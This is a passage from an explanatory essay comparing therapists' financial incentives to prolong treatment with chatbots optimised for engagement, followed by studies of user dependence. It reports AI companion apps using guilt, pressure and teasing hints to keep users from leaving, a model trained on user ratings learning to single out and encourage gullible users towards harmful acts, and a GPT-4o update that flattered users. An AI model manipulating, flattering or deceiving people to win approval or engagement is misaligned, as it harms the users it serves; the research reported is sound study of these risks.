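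*Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression*, a review, describes two trials that followed patients after maintenance treatment stopped. In a small, older trial by Blackburn and colleagues, 23% of patients who had received cognitive therapy relapsed during follow-up, compared with 78% of those who had taken medication. DeRubeis, Zajecka and colleagues followed people with chronic or recurrent depression for three years. About three-quarters had another episode, whether they had received antidepressants alone or with cognitive therapy, so the lasting skills that cognitive therapy is supposed to teach gave these patients no visible protection.

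It isn't clear why the two trials differ. Patients in the second trial had long histories of depression, and all of them took medication during treatment, so they may have had less chance to learn that they could improve by their own efforts. Whatever the explanation, a therapist can't assume that a client with chronic depression who learned the method and did her homework will stay well.

Neither trial compared people who continued therapy with similar people who stopped, so neither shows whether Marek's therapist should carry on. His three good years don't show this either, since he might have had them anyway. The therapist could find out more by seeing him every six weeks, then every two months, with a questionnaire in between and an agreement to return to monthly sessions if his score rises reliably. This is a mild form of withdrawal test, which measures how a person does after a period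 without the helper. The same kind of test could be used with an AI coach. But the risks differ greatly between clients. If Ruth's trial break goes badly, she has an unpleasant train journey, whereas Marek could end up in hospital for the fifth time. He could reasonably decide that an hour a month is worth spending to avoid that risk.

Therapists who treat complex disorders make a different argument for long treatment. They would say that someone with a personality disorder has had the same difficulties since adolescence and can't be expected to overcome them in a few months. Robinson's review supports them, because it found slow progress with characterological symptoms. But this shows only that these clients take a long time to improve, not that a longer course of therapy would help them more than a shorter one.

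The best way to test how the length of therapy affects its results is to randomly assign people to longer or shorter versions of the same therapy. Juul and colleagues found only 19 such trials, all at high risk of bias, and judged the evidence unclear. One trial studied 240 people with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense emotions and unstable relationships. They received either six or twelve months of dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to manage such emotions. The trial found no sign of a difference in quality of life, symptoms or daily functioning. Another trial compared 20 weeks with three years of psychodynamic therapy, which explores how past relationships shape present ones, for people with depression or anxiety. It also found no evidence of a difference in symptoms or functioning.

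The comparison was demanding for the shorter treatments because Juul and colleagues used the results closest to the end of the longer treatment. By then, people in the shorter one had been without it for about six months or for more than two and a half years. Some may have found other help, which would hide a real advantage of the longer therapy. The borderline trial was also too small to show whether the extra six months prevent suicide attempts, which matters more for many of these clients than a difference of a few points on a questionnaire.

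There is no good evidence that a second year of therapy usually helps such a client, but no trial has shown that it is useless for everyone. The therapist therefore has to decide based on the client's own record. If she has gone from harming herself weekly to once in three months and is still improving, there is a case for continuing for another few months and then reviewing again. If she hasn't improved in the past year, her diagnosis explains why progress is difficult, but it isn't a reason to repeat the same treatment.

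## What rewards therapists and software for keeping people longer?

When the questionnaires show that Ruth is well, her therapist may still lose money by ending therapy, at least until another client takes her Thursday hour. Most therapists would probably deny that this affects their judgement, and many would be right, but asking them doesn't settle the matter. Comparing therapists under different payment systems is not much better, because their clients differ too. A Dutch reform in 2008 gave economists a better test.

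### Dutch therapists and the 1,800th minute

The reform changed how self-employed psychologists and psychiatrists were paid. They provided about a tenth of the country's specialist outpatient and short-term mental health care. Large institutions provided the rest, and their staff stayed on fixed salaries. Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2015), in *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care*, compared the two groups using national records for 2008 to 2010.

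Under the new schedule, a self-employed therapist received one fee for a whole course of treatment. The fee rose only when total treatment time reached certain thresholds, including 800, 1,800 and 3,000 minutes. Suppose Tom had seen a self-employed Dutch psychologist for his depression. The psychologist would earn about €2,050 if treatment stopped after 28 hours, but about €3,700 if it lasted 30 hours (1,800 minutes). The fee would not rise again until treatment reached 50 hours (3,000 minutes).

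Nothing about depression changes at the 1,800th minute, so if treatments tend to end just after it, the fee is almost certainly the reason. In an earlier version of the paper, Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2014) express the therapist's choice as a formula. The therapist picks the length of treatment, x, that gives the highest value of

U = B(x, θ) + α[P(x) − cx]

B is the benefit to a patient whose illness has severity θ, P is the fee, and c is the therapist's cost per minute, including lost free time. The weight the therapist gives to profit relative to the patient's benefit is α. P stays the same between thresholds, so another minute adds to the therapist's costs without raising the fee. The therapist stops once the extra benefit to the patient has fallen to αc. Shortly before a threshold, it can be worth continuing to reach the higher fee.

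The records fit this model well. Among salaried staff, the number of treatments changed smoothly with length, but among self-employed therapists, unusually few treatments ended just before a threshold and unusually many just after it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these data, assuming that the surplus treatments after each threshold were the ones missing before it. They estimated that therapists had extended about 11–13% of treatments past the next threshold, and that this raised costs by 7–9%. In the earlier version, they estimated the average extension of these treatments at about 200 minutes, or a little over three one-hour sessions.

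The study doesn't show whether the extra sessions did any harm, and clients who still had symptoms may have welcomed them. Some sessions may not have taken place, since a therapist with 1,750 minutes on record could reach the threshold by adding an hour that never happened. The literature on credence goods would call that overcharging rather than overtreatment, and it would cost the insurer money without making anyone more dependent. In either case, hardly anybody had a reason to object, because patients paid only a small annual deductible and insurers bore no financial risk for mental health care in those years.

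### When the money favours stopping

The same schedule rewarded therapists for ending treatment sooner when no threshold was near. Tom's psychologist would earn the same fee after thirty-one hours as after forty-five, so stopping at thirty-one would free fourteen hours for other clients. Douven and colleagues estimated that, on these flat parts of the schedule, self-employed therapists treated people for 2–7% less time than salaried ones did.

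This estimate is less certain than the one for the thresholds. In the 2014 version, the gap between the two groups was 22% for all patients, but mostly because the institutions treated sicker people. Among depressed patients of similar severity, the gap was only about 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

Douven and colleagues cite two American studies that found larger differences. Jennison and Ellis (1987) reported that therapists had 18% more visits a month after moving from a salary to a fee per visit. Rosenthal (2000) found that providers on a salary cut their visits by 20–25% compared with those who still earned a fee per visit. More visits per therapist could mean more clients rather than longer treatment, so these figures are weaker evidence about Ruth than they seem.

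Session caps give therapists an even stronger incentive to stop treatment, because they earn nothing more from a client who can't pay for herself once she reaches the cap. A fixed payment per client has a similar effect, because slow improvers like Tom become the least profitable to treat. Abolishing the fee per session would therefore give therapists a financial reason to drop Tom, even though it would remove one for keeping Ruth.

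A salary doesn't guarantee short treatment either. In 2012 and 2013 the Dutch government stopped covering some diagnoses and made patients pay more of the cost. The number of patients fell by about 20%. In *Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock*, Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2021) thought that self-employed therapists who cared strongly about income might lengthen treatment to make up for their losses. They didn't, probably because the next threshold was usually too far away to be worth reaching. The institutions lengthened treatment by 8%, even though their staff earned nothing extra.

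Before patient numbers fell, adults had waited about five weeks for a first appointment and another five for treatment to start, so the institutions had probably been rationing their time. With fewer patients, they spent more time on each one. Douven and colleagues think the staff expected this to help, but patients' scores for general functioning were no better at the end. The researchers call this suggestive evidence of overtreatment. The therapist assigns the score as a single number from 0 to 100, so it could have missed some real improvement.

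Personal motives still matter. Self-employed therapists reacted differently to the fee steps, and *Do Extrinsically Motivated Mental Health Care Providers Have Better Treatment Outcomes?* (2015) links those differences to how long treatment lasted and how it turned out. Summarizing related work, Douven and colleagues say that the more altruistic therapists treated people for less time and reported better results. But a salaried therapist with good intentions might well keep seeing Ruth too, just because there is a free hour on Thursdays and she seems to enjoy the sessions.

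### How software comes to favour longer use

A company can likewise end up with a chatbot that keeps people using it longer, without anyone having planned this. For example, a company that sells an AI coach for people who are afraid of travelling might run an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of two versions. In version A, the coach tells a user who has managed three train journeys to plan the fourth by herself. In version B, it offers to plan the fourth with her. After thirty days, 40% of the version A group and 44% of the version B group could still be using the app.

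If the company decides by retention, the share of people still using the product after a given time, it will release version B. The staff may not know that the offer to plan the next journey made the difference, because two versions of a language model can differ in thousands of small ways. Although nobody at the company wanted anxious travellers to need an app, twenty such decisions could produce a coach that is very good at making them depend on it.

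The same thing can happen during training. Developers commonly train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a reply or whether they will keep chatting. They then use its scores to adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring replies more often. If the scores come from ratings or continued use, training strengthens whatever raises them, including explaining things clearly and telling good jokes, but also flattering users and hinting that they can't manage alone.

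### The Chai experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually frank example of designing software to keep people longer. It describes an effort to make the company's chatbot more engaging, measured mainly by conversation length and retention.

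They began with records of past conversations. In the main version of the method, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a certain number of further messages. A threshold of two worked best. They then trained a reward model to predict this label. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself on these scores, so all the change came from choosing among replies it might have given anyway.

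This lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a test that followed new users for thirty days, the researchers compared reward models with different targets. Choosing replies likely to keep the conversation going made conversations 24% longer and raised retention by 12%. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject by asking for a new one made conversations only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Combining the two targets raised retention by 30%. All of these are percentage increases over the same chatbot without a reward model, so a 30% gain in retention could mean keeping 13% of users instead of 10%.

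The paper contains placeholders where some figures should be, so its smaller results deserve caution. But whatever the missing figures are, its labelling rule marks the last replies before every conversation ends as failures, however good they were. If Ruth were standing on a platform and a chatbot told her to put her phone away and get on the train, and she did, that reply would count against the behaviour that produced it. This perhaps does little damage on an app for chatting with fictional characters, but in a coach it would penalise advice that worked.

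Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. That is plausible, and it may be all an entertainment company needs to know. But the researchers didn't measure whether users were better off or had meant to spend that much time on the app.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, while the software can still send a message to persuade her to stay.

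The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o, a language model, play the user in 1,200 short conversations. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye message and recorded the app's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no such replies. The researchers had included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it to behave differently.

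They then tested the same kinds of reply on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a purpose-built AI companion for fifteen minutes, then said goodbye. The companion's reply varied at random, and participants were free to leave. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange of this kind and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers on the five apps | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) | Intention to stop using the app |
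|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| The chatbot will suffer | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| A hint of something still to come | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical restraint, described in words | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

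The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some answers combined tactics. Every tactic the researchers tested kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The most effective was the hint, such as a remark that the chatbot had one more thing to say before the user left. De Freitas and colleagues report up to a fourteenfold increase in messages, though this came to less than a minute and a half of extra chat. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

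Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other answers. Many people were also being polite. Enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to go.

The last column of the table helps explain which tactics a company is likely to keep. Threats of restraint and pleas of suffering made people want to quit the app, so a company that tracks cancellations has a reason to remove them. The hint kept people longest and put them off no more than a neutral goodbye did. A company that keeps whatever raises use without raising complaints will therefore keep the hint.

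This is the opposite of a therapist's planned ending, which prepares the client to leave. The comparison isn't exact, since saying goodbye to an app usually ends one conversation, not the whole relationship. A closer parallel would be a therapist who brought up something important every Thursday just as Ruth was getting ready to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these answers result from training, the developers' instructions or a side effect of either. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so a jealous lover who grabs the user's arm may simply be in character. Chai had the lowest rate of such answers among the five apps, although its developers had published a method for lengthening conversations two years earlier. That counts against a simple link between optimising for use and trying to stop users from leaving.

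### Training on approval

Ratings seem a better signal than time spent because a user who clicks a thumbs-up has judged the reply, but she does so within seconds, before she can know how following the advice will turn out. Hannah, for example, would have given a thumbs-up every time her therapist edited her messages.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from such ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even for its time and had already had safety training. In all but one setting, the same model also supplied the simulated users' ratings. In the therapy setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds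 of training, the model was encouraging the harmful behavior.

In a more realistic variant, only some users rewarded encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent. Even when the susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the others sensible advice. A developer who read fifty conversations at random would find, on average, one with a susceptible user, and might well mistake a bad reply in it for an accident.

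In the simulated therapy conversations, users' immediate approval was enough to teach the model harmful behaviour. Each conversation contained only one reply, so the model had no later messages to plan for. Myopic training, which rewards a model only for its immediate response and not for later effects on the user, may therefore not protect against dependence, even though it gives the model no reward for making someone come back next week.

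The researchers deliberately made the simulated users vulnerable, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. Adding safety examples to the training data as a safeguard reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although the model scored better on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

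A milder case occurred in a real product a few months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

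When OpenAI tested the update before release, users in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The company didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment would be. But it shows how user approval can mislead a company both in training a model and in deciding whether to release it.

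More recently, in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Hannah's therapist would recognise one pattern, in which some users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or a date, received a finished message and apparently sent it word for word.

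The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average, except when the user seemed to have already acted on the advice, or adopted the judgement, and regretted it. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

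The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covered a whole conversation, only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them. A user might have given a high rating because Claude wrote a good message. Still, if these replies had put people off, the ratings should have been lower, and a company that trained on the raw ratings would risk producing more such replies.

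Companies usually train on something more refined than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on judgements about which of several replies is better. This one was meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude produce 32 candidate replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Stronger selection made little difference to how common disempowering replies were. This was better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model still did little to prevent such replies. The program that judged the replies was also inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

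### Where the comparison with therapists breaks down

A Dutch psychologist who prolongs treatments past the 1,800th minute affects only their own clients, while a new version of a chatbot can change the conversations of millions of people on the same day. If it harms one user in a thousand, an app with ten million users has harmed ten thousand people, and each of them may look like an isolated case. Because updates reach so many users at once, companies can also correct mistakes faster. OpenAI could begin to withdraw its update within three days, but the Netherlands could hardly have changed how all its self-employed therapists work in a week.

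Therapists also have limited hours. Once a practice is full, keeping Ruth means turning away someone who would pay the same fee, so the therapist gains little from it. Douven and colleagues mention that a therapist with too many patients might do best to end treatment soon after a threshold and start with a new patient. A chatbot has no such limit, and one more session costs the company very little.

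Longer conversations still cost a software company some money. Chai's developers got longer conversations when the chatbot drafted more candidate replies, but they settled for four because each doubling also doubled the computing cost. Whether the extra time is worth paying for depends on how the company earns its money. An app that shows advertisements, as Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie did when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, earns more from every extra minute. An app with a flat monthly subscription, like a gym, earns most from someone who keeps paying and rarely uses it. Its owner has a strong reason to discourage Ruth from cancelling, but little reason to lengthen tonight's conversation.

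Most therapy sessions have no supervisor present, but a therapist who feels uneasy about a client can raise it with a colleague, who may ask why the client is still coming. When a chatbot coaches someone, nobody at the company is there to feel uneasy. Staff see only averages the next morning, and a user who can no longer decide anything alone looks like a success in those averages.

Companies could know far more than any supervisor of therapists, because they have records of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues screened conversations with a tool that groups and summarises them while protecting users' privacy. No licensing board could examine therapy on that scale. But the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could easily miss dependence like Hannah's. To detect it, a company would have to follow the same people over time, which raises harder questions about privacy.

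### Do people stay because it helps?

Developers can reply that people mostly come back to things that do them good. This is a fair point, especially about the first weeks. An AI coach can't help somebody who deletes it after two days, and therapists worry for the same reason about clients who leave early. Ruth's regular attendance at the beginning was a good sign.

The argument weakens as time passes. Someone who still uses a travel coach after a year may be like Marek or like Hannah, and someone who has stopped may have recovered or given up. Retention is the same within each pair, so a company that measures only retention can't tell whether its coach is helping. Asking people why they are leaving and whether they have reached their goal would distinguish some of these cases with little effort.

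The farewell experiments show that extra use doesn't always reflect enjoyment, but they cover only the last minute or two of a conversation and don't explain why people opened the app. Chai's thirty-day test is more useful to developers who want to defend retention. Replies that users didn't reject brought people back more often than replies chosen to prolong the conversation, so a company can keep more of its users without aiming for longer chats. However, a retention measure would still count a user who recovers and leaves as a loss.

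A company could instead charge for goals reached, as when an employer buys coaching for its staff. It would then earn nothing by keeping Ruth after she was well. But like the Dutch therapists, it would have a reason to focus more on the threshold than on the client. It might steer people towards easy goals, turn away those who improve slowly, or declare Ruth cured after two short journeys on a quiet line.

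## Do chatbots make people dependent, and what happens when they are withdrawn?

Retention figures can't distinguish a user like Marek from one like Hannah, so researchers who study dependence usually give users questionnaires about loneliness, attachment to the chatbot and loss of control over using it. In the more informative studies, researchers also randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot, or to go without one.

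### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, reported a four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice they called engaging. They also assigned each person to personal topics (such as what she was most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or topics of her own choice, making nine groups in all.

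Participants reported how lonely they felt and how much they saw family and friends. A 1-to-5 scale for emotional dependence covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Another scale measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. Most people scored low on both scales, and emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week.

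For the same amount of time spent with the chatbot, people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those who discussed personal topics ended it slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. All these differences were small, with coefficients of 0.11 or less on scales spanning three or four points.

Results "for the same amount of time spent" are hard to interpret because people used the engaging voice for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for typing. Suppose the engaging voice makes each minute a little healthier but also keeps people talking longer, and the extra minutes make them more dependent. Comparing people at equal usage times would show the benefit and leave out the harm. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice at random, but not how long people used it, so a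 comparison that holds time constant is no longer purely between random groups.

Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers warn that the season or the holidays could explain both changes. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any attachment that formed in the first few days is included in the baseline.

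The trial became best known for a different result, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. Time spent was most strongly linked to emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to go on after the first five minutes. Their average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28, and the random assignment does not explain why some people talked for so much longer than others.

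### Why heavy use is weak evidence of dependence

Suppose Tom, who lives alone, talks to a chatbot for half an hour a day, while Ruth, who has friends to see, talks to it for five minutes. Tom will probably be lonelier than Ruth a month later even if the chatbot has no effect on either of them, in which case his loneliness would have caused his heavy use.

Fang and colleagues allowed for this by adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start. That helps, but it can't account for changes during the month. If the cousin Tom rings every week stopped answering in week two, Tom might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and his starting score wouldn't reflect either change.

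A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Her distress and reliance went together, but by her account the lack of other people came first. Loneliness may also be both a cause and an effect of reliance. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use could isolate them further from the people around them.

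The same ambiguity appears on a larger scale in OpenAI's records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use with the results of the four-week trial. Most people used the chatbot for tasks or neutral conversation. The heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with others. People who were lonely at the start also tended to do worse, which we would expect if loneliness drives at least some heavy use.

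Surveys can link chatbot use to better or worse outcomes, depending on what they measure. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* summarises a survey of Japanese adults that linked companion use to higher wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people. The Guangzhou results don't prove that using AI for company reduced loneliness or that dependence increased it, because the survey measured people at one point in time and they had chosen how to use the software.

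Following people for longer helps only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and had come to use it more for company and confide in it more. People who used it heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

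Heavy use at the start predicted lower wellbeing a year later only through use at the time of the second survey, after the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing. The data fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots displace human company. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all at once, so the same pattern would appear if users' friends had moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer that survey, and they may have been the ones who had lost interest.

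To tell whether chatbots change people or attract people who already differ, researchers have to decide who gets the chatbot. They need a comparison group that goes without it, and preferably another that does something equally pleasant, because fifteen minutes of almost any absorbing activity might make someone feel less lonely. They should take the first measurements before anyone has used the chatbot, and keep in touch with people who drop out. To test the effect of heavy use, they could randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

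Even a randomised trial could miss dependence like Hannah's if it measured only distress and attachment. It should also test how well people manage without the chatbot at whatever they wanted help with. Researchers could also record urges to use the chatbot as they occur. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 frequent users in South Korea gave up such tools for four days and could open an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use them. The sample is too small to show how common strong urges are, but a diary could capture urges that a monthly questionnaire misses.

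### Warmer chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's manner, and little else, to test whether that manner creates attachment. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards a particular behaviour when added and away from it when subtracted. The behaviour here was relationship-seeking, which included showing feelings, claiming experiences of its own and taking a personal interest in the user.

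The researchers set the strength at five levels, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned half to discuss their emotional lives and half to debate British policy. A further random split gave half of the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

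Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). A gambler may want the next game badly while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues found signs of a similar split. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more.

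Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Those who used the warm versions rated their sadness about 6 points higher than those who used the cold versions, and their sadness grew faster. Over the month, they also became more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, again by about 6 points, but they didn't find the chatbot any more helpful.

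These results support the claim that wanting rose while liking fell, but "wanting" here is mostly sadness at an ending. It rose with the cold versions too, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. Someone can be sorry that an evening class is ending without depending on it. The change in people's intentions is better evidence of dependence, although people who say they may look for AI companionship may not do so.

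Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of individual participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. About a quarter would have landed in this category if people's scores had simply drifted up or down by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative. The warm versions added roughly one such person for every 23 users, or about 4 percentage points. For people who discussed their feelings with a warm version, compared with those who debated policy with a cold one, the increase was about one in 11.

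Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.3. A developer who avoids gushing replies may therefore still build a chatbot whose warmth is close to the level that produces the most attachment.

After four weeks, people with warm chatbots were no better or worse off than people with cold ones in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small differences. The mood of people with warm chatbots improved more right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month. If Ruth became fonder of a chatbot every week and gained nothing from the extra fondness, its warmth would arguably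 have made her rely on it more than served her goals, though it would not yet have done her any harm that these scales could detect.

People who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. The emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, because compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, so this comparison is less secure than the others.

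### Trials with better or no results

Some controlled trials have found that chatbots help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to an AI companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. The companion reduced loneliness, but the control group was given nothing to do for those fifteen minutes, and the study was too short to show whether anyone came to depend on the relief.

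*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a fairer comparison. For 21 days, one group chatted with Replika, a companion app, and the other played word games such as Wordle. Both groups earned bonuses for taking part on most days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness among the 183 participants, and that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika when participants were checked four weeks later.

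This result is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive by nature, but it doesn't show that they are safe for everyone. If one person in a hundred became badly dependent on Replika, we would expect a trial of this size to include about one such person, whose score would barely change the average.

A chatbot built for a particular purpose may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that gave no manipulative replies to goodbyes in the study by De Freitas and colleagues. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell faster among those with it. The decline in both groups was presumably because students make friends as the months go by, so without a control group, all of the decline would have been attributed to the app.

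Chatbots could also affect how people feel about each other without changing their general wellbeing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such an effect for chatbots that flatter and agree. If Hannah's chatbot always took her side, her sister's objections might start to feel like hard work. She could then turn to the chatbot more for years before the effect showed up in a questionnaire about depression or life satisfaction.

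### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid some of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days. The rest had to stop for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers could also detect ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

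People in the two-week group became less lonely than those in the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They also reported more in-person contact with others and more support from them. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after everybody could use AI again. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas, although only about 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help they would have sought from AI. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

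This is surprising because few of these people had gone to ChatGPT for company, and more than four in five used it mainly to get things done. But practical use may also replace contact with other people. Someone who asks a chatbot how to mend a tap, for example, might otherwise have phoned her father.

Participants who normally spent more minutes a day with AI did not benefit more from the break, but those with older ChatGPT accounts did. Using AI for several years may change whom people ask for help more than long sessions do. However, account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

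On average, two weeks without AI didn't change these users' mood, general wellbeing or time spent working. If they had been dependent in the way smokers are, we would expect many of them to have been miserable. For ordinary ChatGPT users, then, going without seems to do little harm or good. At the later follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in charge of their own lives, but these differences hadn't appeared at the end of the break, so they need confirming.

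The trial was open only to people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI, and someone badly dependent on a chatbot would probably have refused. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and may have guessed the purpose. But if they had only been saying what the researchers wanted to hear, they would probably have reported better mood too. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

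People who can't stop are more visible in online forums. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collected users' accounts of trying to give up chatbots. Some succeeded by deleting the app, but one user repeatedly deleted an account and all the chats and still went back. Others did better when they replaced role-play with writing or drawing, or made time for friends. Repeated failed attempts to stop are much stronger evidence of dependence than long hours of use, because the person has decided to stop and can't. But people post in such forums because they are struggling, so their stories don't show how many others stopped without difficulty.

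### How many users are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI looked for attachment that seemed to come at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A rate of 0.15% would be 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

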